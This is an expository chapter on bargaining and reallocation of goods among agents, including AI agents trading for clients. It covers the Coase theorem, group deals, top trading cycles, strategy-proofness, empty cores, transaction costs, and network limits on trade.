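Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume every agent has unlimited money. An agent may need to pay almost as much as the best allocation would add to the value of its goods. They consider this assumption defensible when agents contract out tasks but questionable when agents share out resources, because it makes one resource, money, unlimited.

In the deadlock with additive values, whether the agents trade can depend on a small amount of cash. A seller will not accept less than \$2, so the three agents stay deadlocked if none of them has at least that much. If Ada alone has \$2.50, the same money can fund all three sales. She pays it to Cleo for the lens, Cleo pays it to Ben for the book, and Ben pays it back to Ada for the camera.

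The quasi-linear assumption is also less plausible for larger purchases, because it is roughly right only if payments are small compared with wealth. Kazumura and colleagues consider it unrealistic for auctions of mines or radio spectrum, where bidders may run into budget limits. When budgets matter, the final allocation can depend on who owned the goods at first, as it did when Ben's wealth affected how he valued the camera.

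Unequal wealth also affects who gains from side payments. Sundar and colleagues simulated 10,000 students who chose rooms and then paid each other to swap. When all students had \$10,000, none ended up worse off than under a system without payments. When budgets were as unequal as real incomes, richer students gained more, although the advantage of extra wealth shrank as budgets grew.

An agent that knows only its client's ranking must also estimate dollar values before it can offer or accept a payment. Language models may do this badly, since they judged priced items inconsistently in the experiment described earlier. An agent that overestimates what a lens is worth to its client may pay too much for it and leave the client worse off.

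## What do deals among three or more agents achieve?

A *group deal* is a single exchange agreed to by three or more agents. Group deals can break deadlocks that payments between pairs cannot, such as the one over student rooms. They can also break the deadlock over the camera, the lens and the book without money.

### Ideal exchanges

Lü replaces trade between pairs with what he calls *ideal exchanges*, in which any number of agents can take part. The agents may move from an allocation $A$ to a different allocation $A'$ if at least one agent prefers its new bundle and no agent prefers its old one. Since his agents have no ties, every agent must either keep exactly what it had or gain:

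$$A'(i)=A(i)\ \text{ or }\ A(i)\prec_i A'(i)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

The agents stop when no such $A'$ exists. Lü proves that they always stop and that the final allocation is always efficient. He presents this result as the Coase theorem.

Trading still has to stop. Each group deal changes the bundles of at least two agents, all of whom gain, so the total of the agents' rank numbers rises by at least 2. The earlier limit of $n(2^m-1)/2$ deals therefore still applies, however large the groups are. The agents stop only when every possible change would hurt somebody, so the final allocation is efficient by definition. Lü concedes that the proof "seems almost tautological", since he defines an ideal exchange in terms of efficiency.

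Endriss and colleagues had already proved the same result for agents who may have ties. Their agents accept any deal in which nobody loses and at least one agent gains. Requiring every participant to gain would not guarantee efficiency. Suppose Ada has a drum that is worth nothing to her, and Ben would like it but owns nothing she wants. If Ada insisted on gaining, she would keep the drum, and the allocation would be inefficient. With money, Ben could pay her a cent for it, and both would gain.

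One large enough group deal can reach an efficient allocation, because it can move every good to any agent at once. Endriss and colleagues prove the stronger result that any sequence of group deals ends at an efficient allocation if each deal helps somebody and hurts nobody. Agents can therefore make whatever such deals they find, in any order, without getting stuck at an allocation that could still be improved. They can also stop early without leaving anyone worse off than at the start.

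An early deal can still rule out a particular efficient allocation. In an earlier example, Ada and Ben both wanted Cleo's camera most, and all three agents preferred a certain allocation to the starting one. Once Ben has swapped his lens for the camera, Cleo has her first choice and would be worse off under that allocation. If agents can make side payments, an early deal doesn't lower the final total welfare. Endriss and colleagues prove that any sequence of group deals with payments ends at the highest total, because whenever a higher total exists, some payments make everyone involved want to move to it.

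### Deals that nothing else can replace

Group deals are harder to arrange than swaps, so it would be convenient if some simpler set of deals were enough. Endriss and colleagues prove that almost no deal can be left out. Their theorem covers every deal that does not split into independent parts, meaning two smaller deals with no agent in common. For example, a deal in which Ada gives Ben a camera and Cleo gives Dana a book splits into two gifts. The three-way exchange of the camera, the book and the lens does not split. *For every deal that does not split, there are preferences and a starting allocation from which the agents cannot reach an efficient allocation without that exact deal.*

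The proof is short when agents have only rankings. Suppose a deal leads from $A$ to $A'$, every agent whose bundle changes ranks its new bundle first and its old bundle second, and every other agent ranks its present bundle first. Then any acceptable deal from $A$ must leave each agent with its bundle in $A$ or its bundle in $A'$.

Suppose some third allocation $B$ did this. Some agents would then have their new bundles in $B$ while the others still had their old ones. The original deal would split into a move from $A$ to $B$ involving only the first group and a move from $B$ to $A'$ involving only the second. Since the deal does not split, no such $B$ exists, and the agents can only make the original deal or stay at the inefficient allocation $A$.

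Endriss and colleagues extend the result to agents who can pay each other by using numerical values instead of rankings. Each agent values its old and new bundles at 1 and all others at 0, except that one agent whose bundle changes values only its new bundle at 1. The total value is then $n-1$ at $A$, $n$ at $A'$, and at most $n-1$ everywhere else. A deal with payments has to raise the total, so the only possible deal from $A$ is the original one to $A'$.

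Some of these preferences are odd. For example, if the deal requires Ada to give away everything she owns, then in the proof she prefers owning nothing. Endriss and colleagues note that in a market without money, such a deal is never necessary if every agent would rather have something than nothing. But circular exchanges can still be necessary with ordinary preferences, as in the example of the camera, the book and the lens.

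So a trading protocol that limits how many agents or goods a deal can include will leave agents stuck at an inefficient allocation in some markets, however much time and computing power they have. If deals can include at most ten agents, eleven agents in Brandt and Wilczynski's circular market cannot trade at all. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much welfare is lost. In the simulations by Damamme and colleagues, where every agent held one good, allowing three-way exchanges made little difference to total welfare.

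### Top trading cycles

Agents who can make group deals still have to find them. When each agent owns exactly one good, a procedure called *top trading cycles* does this quickly. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974 and credited it to the mathematician David Gale. It works in rounds:

1. Every agent points to the owner of its favourite good, which may be the agent itself.
2. If one follows the pointers from agent to agent, they must eventually return to somebody already visited, so there is at least one cycle. Each agent in a cycle takes the good it wants and leaves the market with it.
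3. The remaining agents point again, considering only the remaining goods, and the procedure repeats until nobody is left.

In the deadlock, Ada has the camera and wants the lens, so she points to Cleo. Cleo wants the book and points to Ben, and Ben wants the camera and points to Ada. All three are in one cycle, so they all get their first choice in the first round.

In the market where Ada and Ben both want Cleo's camera, Ada has the book and Ben has the lens, which is Cleo's first choice. Ada and Ben both point to Cleo, and Cleo points to Ben. Ben and Cleo swap and leave, and Ada keeps the book, her last choice. If Ada had received the lens, Ben the camera and Cleo the book, all three would have been better off than when they started. The procedure does not choose that allocation because Cleo can do better by swapping with Ben alone.

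In general, no group of agents can do better than the resulting allocation by trading their original goods only among themselves. Economists call the set of allocations with this property the *core*, and here it always contains exactly one allocation. That allocation is efficient because agents who leave in the first round have their favourites, agents who leave in the second can improve only by taking something from those who left in the first, and so on.

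Top trading cycles is also *strategy-proof*, meaning no agent gains by misreporting its ranking. Suppose Ada leaves in the third round. The cycles of the first two rounds form without her, whatever she reports, so she could not have obtained those goods. She also loses nothing by asking for her favourite first, because agents whose pointers lead to her keep pointing that way until she leaves.

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that top trading cycles is the only strategy-proof rule that never leaves an agent worse off than at the start and always reaches an efficient allocation. *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects* (Ekici, 2024) proves that it is still the only such rule if efficiency is replaced by a weaker requirement, that no two agents are left wanting to swap.

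Ekici's condition on pairs looks much weaker than efficiency. Suppose seven agents each have a different favourite among seven goods arranged in a circle, and each agent ranks the goods clockwise from its favourite. The only efficient allocation gives every agent its favourite, but there are more than 128 allocations at which no two agents want to swap. In one of them, every agent has its fourth choice.

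The three-agent deadlock shows why the weaker condition is still enough. *TTC Domains* (Goel and Tamura, 2025) uses the following argument for cycles of any length. Suppose a rule meets Ekici's three conditions, and Ben and Cleo report their true rankings. Each of them must then receive either their first choice or the good they already own. Consider three rankings that Ada could report.

1. *Book, camera, lens.* Ada and Ben now want each other's goods. If they both kept what they had, they would want to swap, so Ada must get the book.
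2. *Lens, book, camera.* Ada could get the book by giving the first report, so a strategy-proof rule must give her the lens or the book. If she got the book, Ben would get the camera and Cleo would keep the lens. Ada and Cleo would then want to swap, so Ada must get the lens.
3. *Lens, camera, book*, her true ranking. Ada could get the lens by giving the second report, so the rule must give it to her now. Cleo must then get the book and Ben the camera.

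The rule has to carry out the three-way exchange even though none of the conditions mentions groups of three.

Suppose agents report their rankings to a program that carries out mutually beneficial swaps in some fixed order until none remain. This rule never leaves an agent worse off or a pair wanting to swap. But unlike top trading cycles, it leaves Ada, Ben and Cleo deadlocked, so by Ekici's theorem it cannot be strategy-proof. If Ada submits her second report, which falsely ranks the book above her camera, the program swaps her camera for Ben's book and then the book for Cleo's lens. This is the same temporary loss that could break the deadlock earlier, but here Ada has to lie about her ranking to take it.

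### Limits on the size of exchanges

Some exchanges have to be small. In kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors trade donors, and a large cycle requires many simultaneous operations. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, prove that no strategy-proof rule that limits cycle size can meet three very weak conditions. An agent whose first choice is its own good must keep it. Two agents who each want the other's good most must swap. If Ada's first choice is Ben's good and Ben's second choice is Ada's good, then either Ben must get his first choice or the two must swap.

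Ekici and Yenmez show that top trading cycles is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies these conditions, and it sometimes requires a cycle that includes every agent. So if cycles must be smaller than the market, no strategy-proof rule can satisfy the conditions.

If deals are limited to two agents, the conditions can fail even if everybody is honest. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have their usual rankings but each starts with their last choice, so Ada has the book, Ben the lens and Cleo the camera. If Ada and Ben swap, Ada gets her first choice and Ben his second, while Cleo keeps her last. But Ben and Cleo would both have done better by swapping with each other. That swap would have left out Ada, who could have offered Cleo a better one. A swap between Ada and Cleo would have left out Ben, who could have offered Ada a better one.

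In an earlier section, Ada, Ben and Cleo all reached their first choice from this starting point through ordinary swaps, because Ben could pass on to Cleo the book he had received from Ada. The limit matters when a good can change hands only once, like a transplanted kidney. Ekici and Yenmez point out that their result assumes strict rankings. If patients are indifferent between compatible kidneys, strategy-proof rules for two-way exchange do exist.

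### When preferences have a pattern

If all agents have single-peaked preferences, trades between pairs are enough to reach an efficient allocation, as an earlier section explained. Mandal (2025), in *Efficient Reallocation of Indivisible Resources*, proves that they are also enough if all agents have *single-dipped* preferences. In that case, the goods lie along a line and each agent likes goods more the further they lie in either direction from its least favorite, as when people want to live as far as possible from a factory. With such preferences, any allocation at which no two agents want to swap is efficient, however the agents reached it.

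The result fails if some agents have single-peaked preferences and others have single-dipped ones. Preferences were mixed in this way in the earlier deadlock over time slots. Ada and Cleo had single-peaked preferences, but Ben ranked slot 11 first, 9 second and 10 last, so his had a dip at 10. The result also fails if the goods lie on a branching network instead of a line.

Such patterns affect which rules are strategy-proof, because an agent can tell fewer plausible lies. With single-peaked preferences, top trading cycles is no longer the only rule that meets Ekici's conditions. Mandal cites another, the "Crawler", which Sophie Bade described in 2019. With single-dipped preferences, top trading cycles is still the only rule that meets them.

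Goel and Tamura identify exactly which patterns preserve Ekici's theorem. For every subset of the goods, if some permitted ranking puts $a$ first among them and another puts $b$ first, then some permitted ranking must put $a$ first and $b$ second, and another must put $b$ first and $a$ second. Single-peaked preferences violate this condition because an agent may like the 9 o'clock slot best or the 11 o'clock slot best, but nobody can rank 9 first and 11 second, ahead of 10.

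Rules other than top trading cycles can give more agents their first choice. Goel and Tamura describe a market in which two agents want each other's goods most. Top trading cycles has them swap, and everybody else gets their second choice. With 100 agents, a longer cycle would give 98 agents their first choice instead of their second, and only one agent would move from first to second. When the permitted rankings break Goel and Tamura's condition, there is a strategy-proof rule that sometimes chooses such longer cycles, is always efficient and never leaves anybody worse off than at the start.

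### Several goods each

Most traders own more than one good. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (Coreno and Feng, 2024) studies a generalised version of top trading cycles for such markets, such as workers exchanging shifts. Agents report rankings of single goods, not bundles. An agent that receives a good stays in the market until it has traded or kept everything it started with.

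This version is not strategy-proof. Suppose Ada has a camera and a book, Ben has a lens and Cleo has a drum. Ada ranks the lens first, then the drum, the camera and the book. Ben ranks the camera first, then the book, then his own lens. Cleo would give up her drum only for the camera. If Ada is honest, she trades the camera to Ben for the lens. Cleo then refuses the book, so Ada ends up with the lens and the book. If Ada instead claims to prefer the drum to the lens, she trades the camera to Cleo for the drum and then the book to Ben for the lens, and ends up with her two favourite goods.

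Coreno and Feng characterise the procedure using weaker conditions on honesty. One of them, "drop strategy-proofness", requires only that no agent gain by moving a good to the bottom of its ranking. Ada would not gain by putting the lens last, because she would get the drum but refuse to trade the book for the lens.

The procedure may also miss improvements because agents pass on one good at a time. Beynier, Bouveret and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, study cycles in which each agent passes one good to the next. They prove that no such cycle can improve an allocation if and only if the agents could have reached it by choosing goods one at a time, with each agent taking its favourite of those left. Some of these allocations are still inefficient.

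Suppose Ada values a piano at 3 and a guitar and a drum at 2 each, while Ben values the piano at 5 and the other two at 2 each. If Ada chooses first and Ben takes the rest, she has the piano and he has the guitar and the drum. Ada will not give up the piano for the guitar or the drum alone. But if she trades it for both, her total rises from 3 to 4 and Ben's from 4 to 5.

### How hard it is to find a deal

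Ideal exchanges lead to an efficient allocation only if the agents can find them. Suppose five agents own four goods each. There are ten pairs, and each pair can divide its eight goods in 255 new ways, so there are at most 2,550 bilateral trades. A group deal among all five could lead to any of about 95 trillion allocations.

When each agent owns one good, an allocation is inefficient only if there is a cycle of agents in which each prefers the next agent's good to its own, so agents can look for such a cycle instead of checking every allocation. Bart de Keijzer and colleagues proved that when agents can own several goods, deciding whether an allocation can be improved is NP-complete, even if values are additive. Agents can easily check a proposed improvement by adding up values, but there is probably no fast general method for finding one, because such a method would imply P = NP.

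Aziz and colleagues prove that the problem is still this hard even if every agent owns exactly two goods. Their earlier example, in which two agents had to split a list of numbers into equal halves, was hard only when the numbers had many digits. With many agents, the problem is hard even when the numbers are small.

Agents also cannot avoid the difficulty by looking for a final allocation directly. If a fast method could turn any starting allocation into an efficient one without hurting anybody, it could also test whether an allocation is already efficient. The allocation is efficient if nobody gains when the method is run on it, and inefficient if somebody does.

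Aziz and colleagues give fast tests for two kinds of agents. The first kind value every good at one of two amounts. The second have *lexicographic* preferences, meaning they would rather have any one good than all the goods they rank below it together.

There are also fast tests that use only the agents' rankings of single goods. One checks whether an allocation is efficient for at least one set of additive values that fits the rankings, and the other checks whether it is efficient for every such set. Suppose Ada and Ben both rank the piano first, the guitar second and the drum third, and Ada has the piano while Ben has the other two. This allocation is efficient for some values that fit their rankings but not for all, since Ada may value the guitar and the drum together above the piano while Ben does not. An agent that knows only its client's ranking of single goods would have to ask more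 questions to learn whether a trade like this is worthwhile.

### Why a group may fail to agree

Agents may find a group deal that would benefit all of them and still not agree to it, because some may prefer a different deal. In a 1981 example by the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen, two factories, A and B, emit smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. The firms can bargain at no cost, and any two or all three can agree to change how they operate.

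| Who agrees | Joint profit of those who agree | Profit of the firm left out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | – | – | \$35,000 |
| A and B | \$15,000 | \$24,000 | \$39,000 |
| A and C | \$31,000 | \$8,000 | \$39,000 |
| B and C | \$36,000 | \$3,000 | \$39,000 |
| all three | \$40,000 | – | \$40,000 |

On its own, A earns \$3,000, B earns \$8,000 and C earns \$24,000. The total is highest if both factories close and the laundry pays them to close. Suppose the three agree that A will get \$4,750, B \$9,750 and C \$25,500. B and C together get \$35,250, but they could earn \$36,000 by agreeing without A. If B takes \$10,000 and C takes \$26,000, both gain.

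This leaves A with \$3,000. A and B now have \$13,000 together but could earn \$15,000 by making an agreement. If A takes the whole gain, it has \$5,000, and C, now left out, has \$24,000. A and C have \$29,000 together but could earn \$31,000, so they make an agreement that leaves out B. B can then make one of the others a better offer.

No other division avoids this problem. Any two firms gain \$4,000 by cooperating, compared with operating independently, and all three gain \$5,000. Let $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ be the firms' shares of the \$5,000. No pair has a reason to leave only if

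$$x_A+x_B\ge 4000,\qquad x_A+x_C\ge 4000,\qquad x_B+x_C\ge 4000.$$

Adding these up gives $2(x_A+x_B+x_C)\ge 12{,}000$, so the firms would need to share at least \$6,000. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, make the equivalent calculation that the firms' total profit would have to be at least \$41,000. It is only \$40,000, so the core is empty. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, reports that Aivazian and Callen concluded that an empty core makes the Coase theorem impossible to prove.

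The problem disappears if the factories are liable for the smoke. The laundry can then earn \$40,000 by forcing them to close. The smoke would cost it \$16,000, more than the \$15,000 the factories could offer at most for permission to continue. So who holds the rights affects whether the firms can settle on the efficient outcome, which conflicts with the usual reading of Coase.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He supposed that pairs kept making new agreements in a fixed order and split each gain equally. The firms' average profits then settle at about \$4,333 for A, \$9,333 for B and \$25,333 for C. Every firm would be better off with the original three-way division, so if they can foresee this, they all have a reason to stop making new agreements.

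Coase also objected that real contracts are not so easy to break. The firms could agree that a factory must pay the laundry \$10,000 in any period when it restarts production, and that the laundry must pay the excluded firm \$20,000 if it makes a deal with the other. B and C would gain only \$750 by leaving A out, so the penalty would stop them.

Penalties stabilise a contract once all three firms have signed it, but they do not determine which contract the firms sign. Until all three sign, each pair can still threaten to make its own agreement. Coase's averages give each firm a reason to accept some three-way division, but they do not settle how the firms divide the extra \$1,000 that a three-way agreement yields over two-party agreements.

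Agents with only rankings can face the same problem. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each own two goods and each pair has one possible swap. Ada would rather swap with Ben than with Cleo, Ben would rather swap with Cleo than with Ada, and Cleo would rather swap with Ada than with Ben. Each prefers either swap to none and ranks every other change below keeping their own goods. If Ada and Ben agree to swap, Cleo can make Ben a better offer. Ada can then make Cleo a better offer, and Ben can make Ada one, which returns them to the first swap.

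If the agents only discuss these swaps, they may never finish. But if Ada and Ben exchange their goods immediately, Ben no longer has what he needs for the swap with Cleo, so trading stops, and the allocation is efficient. Lü's theorem applies because each deal changes who owns the goods, and any later deal needs the new owners' consent. The theorem does not cover agents that can cancel an agreement before delivery. Even agents that cannot cancel may hold back from trading if they are hiding how much they would accept, which a later section discusses.

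Reputation can play the same role as a penalty. Guzzini and Palestrini assume that a firm that breaks agreements finds later ones more expensive to make. If this cost is high enough, the three-way agreement is stable, and a two-party agreement leads to it. They acknowledge that the firms may still not reach any agreement.

Aivazian and Callen argued in 2003 that transaction costs can make empty cores more common. They were responding to the view, which some readers took from Coase, that such costs would make empty cores rare. Suppose an agreement among $x$ firms costs $x^k$. If $k=1$, the condition for an empty core does not change. If $k>1$, so that each additional firm adds more to the cost than the one before, the core is empty in more cases. Guzzini and Palestrini add that if $k<1$, it is empty in fewer.

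## What happens when trading is costly?

The Coase theorem assumes that bargaining is free. In practice, trading can be costly in at least six ways:

- Goods get lost or damaged on the way to their new owner.
- A marketplace, broker or government charges a fee.
- Finding a partner takes time and effort.
- Agreeing on terms takes time and effort too.
- Somebody has to check that both sides deliver, and act if they don't.
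- Some agents cannot reach each other at all, for example because they use different platforms.

Lü says twice that his model has no transaction costs, on the grounds that every good always has an owner and no good disappears in a trade. These conditions rule out only the first cost on the list. If Ada needs a month to find Ben and another to agree on terms, every good still has an owner. A broker's fee is also compatible with both conditions, as long as the broker counts as one of the agents.

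Lü's trading rule leaves out the other costs. Whenever two agents could both gain from a trade, a trade takes place in the next step, which assumes that agents find each other, agree and deliver. His ideal exchanges assume even more, since everyone in the market may have to find and accept the same deal. The agents' preferences could not reflect these costs anyway, because agents rank only bundles of goods, which do not include lost time.

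### Fees and rankings

An agent with dollar values can subtract a fee from its gain. An agent with only a ranking has no number to subtract from, so the fee has to be part of the bundles it ranks. Suppose agent $i$ gives up $S$, receives $T$ and pays a fee $F$ out of its remaining goods. It should accept only if

$$A(i)\prec_i \bigl(A(i)\setminus(S\cup F)\bigr)\cup T.$$

This also works for costs that are not ordinary goods. If a trade takes an hour, the hour can count as something the agent owns and gives up.

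Suppose Ada has a camera and a token, Ben has a lens and a token, and a marketplace charges each of them one token for a swap.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | lens and token | camera and token | lens | camera |
| Ben | camera and token | camera | lens and token | lens |

If swapping were free, both would get their best outcome. With the fee, Ben would still gain, but Ada would move from her second-best outcome to her third, so she refuses. Ben could get her to agree by paying her fee too, if he had another token and still preferred the camera alone to the lens and two tokens.

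Ada's preference for the lens over the camera is not enough to predict her refusal. Another person with the same preference might rank the lens alone above the camera and the token together, and so would pay the fee. A software agent that knows only how its client ranks the goods therefore can't tell whether a trade is still worthwhile after the fee.

Trading still has to end despite the fees, because the earlier limit on the number of trades applies once the tokens count as goods.

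But fees can make group deals more attractive than trades between pairs. In the earlier deadlock with additive dollar values, three separate sales gave everybody their favourite item, and each sale raised total welfare by \$1. A fee of \$1.10 per sale would block all three. A single three-way exchange raises total welfare by \$3, so it would go ahead at any fee below \$3.

### Is an allocation inefficient if costs keep it in place?

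If the tokens pay for something that a swap uses up, nobody can waive the fee, even though Ada and Ben would both be better off if they could swap for free.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi (1991), in *The Pointlessness of Pareto*, argues that such an allocation is efficient. On his view, transaction costs limit what a society can achieve in the same way as its technology does. An engine that loses less energy to friction is an innovation, not the correction of a mistake, and so is a way of trading with lower transaction costs. If people knew about a change that would help somebody and hurt nobody, and could organise it, they would already have made it. Calabresi concludes that a society "is always or will immediately arrive at a Pareto optimal point".

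He concludes that efficiency is useless as a guide to policy, so people have to argue openly about who should gain and who should lose. He does not mean that existing arrangements are good.

Calabresi argues that if a government could make bargaining easier, or replace it, without anyone expecting to lose, the change would already have happened. He accepts that society can fall short of a weaker standard, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. But if the winners don't compensate the losers, calling the change an improvement requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and rankings provide no basis for that.

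Whether this outcome is efficient depends on what counts as a cost. Suppose the marketplace's fee is pure profit. The marketplace earns nothing from Ada and Ben now, because they don't trade. If it waived Ada's fee, they would swap, Ben would pay one token, and all three would be better off. The only obstacle is that the marketplace doesn't know Ada's ranking. Calabresi counts a lack of knowledge as a cost, but here asking Ada a question could remove it.

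Agents can also get stuck when trading uses up nothing. Riane (2026), in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu*, describes a market in divisible goods where each agent announces its prices and how much it wants to buy from and sell to every other agent. The amount that two agents trade is the smaller of the amounts they announce. If agent $i$ offers to sell $x$ to agent $j$, and $j$ asks to buy $y$, the trade is

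$$q_{ij}=\min(x,y).$$

If every agent announces zero, an agent that changes only its own announcement still trades nothing, because the smaller of the two announced amounts is still zero. So no trade is always an *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own plan alone. This equilibrium is often inefficient, even compared only with allocations that the same trading rules allow.

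Riane also proves that an equilibrium with trade exists whenever a circle of agents could all gain by passing goods to each other one for one. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the agents expect of each other. The equilibrium without trade looks fragile, because an agent loses nothing by making an offer. Also, if Ben could see Ada's offer before replying, he would accept it. But if making an offer costs even a little, an agent that expects no response is better off making none.

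Calabresi could reply that not knowing what others will do is itself a transaction cost, since he counts it as one. But if everything that keeps agents at their current allocation counts as a cost, no observation could show that an allocation is inefficient, and his thesis becomes true by definition. It is still a useful warning against comparing real markets with bargaining that has no transaction costs. Anyone who calls an allocation inefficient should specify which costs they take as fixed. If agents can trade only in pairs, Ada, Ben and Cleo cannot improve on their deadlocked allocation. But a designer who could easily let them make three-way deals has no reason to treat that limit as fixed.

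### When some agents cannot reach each other

Suppose Ada has the 9 o'clock slot on a shared computer, Ben has 10 and Cleo has 11. Ada likes 11 best and 9 least, Cleo likes 9 best and 11 least, and Ben likes 10 best. These preferences are single-peaked, so swaps are guaranteed to reach an efficient allocation if everyone can trade with everyone else. Ada and Cleo swap, and all three then have their favourite slot.

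Now suppose Ada and Cleo can each trade with Ben but not with each other. Ben has his favourite slot and refuses to swap, so Ada and Cleo keep their last choices. Single-peaked preferences therefore no longer guarantee an efficient allocation if even one pair of agents cannot trade.

Even with different preferences, Ada and Cleo could not exchange slots through Ben. He would have to give up the 10 o'clock slot and later take it back, which an agent never does if each swap has to improve its position. Huang and Xiao prove more generally that when agents stand in a line, each good can move in only one direction. A good that moves from the first agent to the fifth takes exactly four swaps, and each of the three agents in between has to prefer it to the good they held before.

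Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski started this line of research on swaps between linked agents in 2017. They asked whether a given good can reach a given agent, whether the agents can reach a given allocation, and how to find an efficient allocation. They call an allocation efficient if no *reachable* allocation is better for somebody and worse for nobody, which is close to Calabresi's view. When Ada and Cleo have no link, their allocation is efficient in this sense because the agents cannot reach any other.

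*Object Allocation Over a Network of Objects* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2021) summarises how hard these questions are for agents with strict rankings. In a star, one agent is linked to all the others, who have no other links. A star with long arms is several lines that meet at one agent, and a tree is any connected network without loops.

| Network | Can a given good reach a given agent? | Can the agents reach a given allocation? | Find an efficient reachable allocation |
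| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | fast method | fast method | fast method |
| Line | fast method | fast method | fast method |
| Star with long arms | NP-complete | fast method | open in 2021 |
| Tree | NP-complete | fast method | open in 2021 |
| Everybody linked | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard |

In a tree, the question about one good is harder than the question about all of them. Only one route connects any two agents, so a target allocation fixes the route of every good. If the question concerns a single good, the others could end up in a huge number of places, and some of these may block its way.

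Li and colleagues also study a version with links between goods instead of agents. Their example is a cloud computing network in which each customer rents one server, and two customers may swap only if their servers are neighbours. Nearly all the results are the same, but there is also a fast method for finding an efficient allocation when the network is a star with long arms. They suggest that a provider could reassign all the servers occasionally and let customers swap locally in between.

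### Finding somebody to trade with

Finding a partner for barter takes longer as the variety of goods grows, but not as the number of people grows. Suppose there are $m$ kinds of goods, and each person has one kind and wants another, both chosen at random. A person Ada meets at random has what she wants with probability $1/m$ and, if so, wants what she has with probability $1/(m-1)$. She therefore needs $m(m-1)$ meetings on average, which is 90 for 10 kinds of goods and 9,900 for 100. If people accept money, she can sell to one person and buy from another, which takes at most $2m$ meetings on average, or 20 for 10 kinds of goods and 200 for 100.

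*Graphical Exchange Mechanisms* (Dubey, Sahi and Shubik, 2015) proves a related result for organised markets. It compares exchange mechanisms by how long it takes to turn one good into another and how hard it is to work out the exchange rate. As the number of goods grows, only the mechanism that uses one good as money keeps both measures below a fixed limit.

Guthmann and Albrecht (2020), in *On the Informational Efficiency of Markets*, study people who buy and sell one kind of good for money. They count how many numbers it takes to describe the outcome when there are $k$ types of buyer and $k$ types of seller. The economist Alex Imas credits them with a different result, that the complexity of finding barter partners grows very quickly as a market gets larger.

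In a competitive market, one price applies to everybody. Together with the trades of all but one of the $2k$ types, that makes $2k$ numbers. (The last type's trade follows from the others, because purchases must equal sales.) If buyers and sellers instead meet at random and bargain, each pairing of types has its own price, which makes $k^2$ prices, and each type may trade differently with each partner. The total is

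$$k^2+2k^2-1=3k^2-1.$$

With 100 types on each side, this is 29,999 numbers instead of 200. A market maker that buys from all sellers at one price and sells to all buyers at another requires only one more number than the competitive market. The journal version, *Market Microstructure and Informational Complexity* (2026), keeps the main conclusion that random search becomes infinitely more complex than a competitive market as the number of types grows.

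In Guthmann and Albrecht's model, the complexity comes from negotiating a separate price with each partner, and money does not remove it. Barterers would face this problem on top of having to find a double coincidence of wants. The count does not measure how long a search takes. As they point out, the low figure for the competitive market also leaves out the work of finding the right price, which may be substantial. *The Complexity of Exchange* (Axtell 2005) reviews evidence that market-clearing prices are too hard to compute centrally for this to be a plausible description of real markets.

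### Do small costs do little harm?

In some markets, agents still get close to an efficient allocation when trading is costly. Suppose agents have additive dollar values and plenty of cash, and each sale of a single good uses up a fee $f$. They stop trading when no sale would raise the value of any good by more than $f$. Each good is then worth at most $f$ less to its owner than to the agent who values it most, so the total value of the $m$ goods is at most $mf$ below the maximum. With 20 goods and a fee of 10 cents, the loss is at most \$2. The agents also never spend more on fees than they gain by trading.

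No such limit exists if agents have only rankings, because a ranking does not distinguish a small loss from a large one. Even with money, a tiny cost can have a large effect if it changes how people set prices. *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining Games* (Lauermann, 2011) cites Peter Diamond's 1971 demonstration of this. Suppose every shop charges \$5 for the same item and it costs a buyer 10 cents to visit another shop. A shopkeeper can raise the price to \$5.05 without losing the buyers already there. Every shopkeeper has the same incentive, so prices climb to the monopoly level, however little it costs to visit another shop. Some people who would have paid more than the item costs to make then go without it.

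Lauermann identifies when a market with vanishing costs approaches the competitive outcome, in which everybody who would gain at a single market-clearing price trades. In the markets he studies, buyers and sellers meet in small groups and bargain. Those who fail to agree wait for the next round, with some risk of dropping out in the meantime. As this risk shrinks to zero, the market approaches the competitive outcome exactly when four conditions hold in the limit:

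- Buyers who value the good more are at least as likely to trade, and sellers with higher costs are at most as likely.
- Traders keep enough of the gains they bring. For example, a buyer who is sure to trade, and values the good at \$1 more than another such buyer, ends up \$1 better off.
- Traders who are not sure to trade are easy for others to meet.
- Any two such traders together expect at least as much as they could gain by trading with each other.

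The conditions can fail even when trading is free. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky found that any price can be an equilibrium in a simple market without transaction costs, as *Bargaining and Markets* recounts. Lauermann traces this to a failure of the fourth condition.

These results concern one kind of good that people buy with money. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed in 1971 that pairwise efficiency is enough for the competitive outcome in such markets. It is not enough when agents with ordinal preferences barter, so making it easier for pairs to trade would not resolve the deadlock over the camera, the lens and the book.

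### Will AI agents make bargaining nearly free?

Many of the costs of trading are the costs of human labour. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor whether people keep them at very low cost. They also describe new costs that agents would create. They regard the overall effect on welfare as an open question and do not claim that markets will become efficient.

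Search costs are likely to fall the most, since software can compare thousands of offers at once. But making it easier for one side to search can create more work for the other. Shahidi and colleagues describe job applicants who use AI to write customised letters, leaving employers with so many applications that choosing among them becomes harder. Sellers may also respond to better searching by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected easier searching on the internet to eliminate price differences, but it largely did not.

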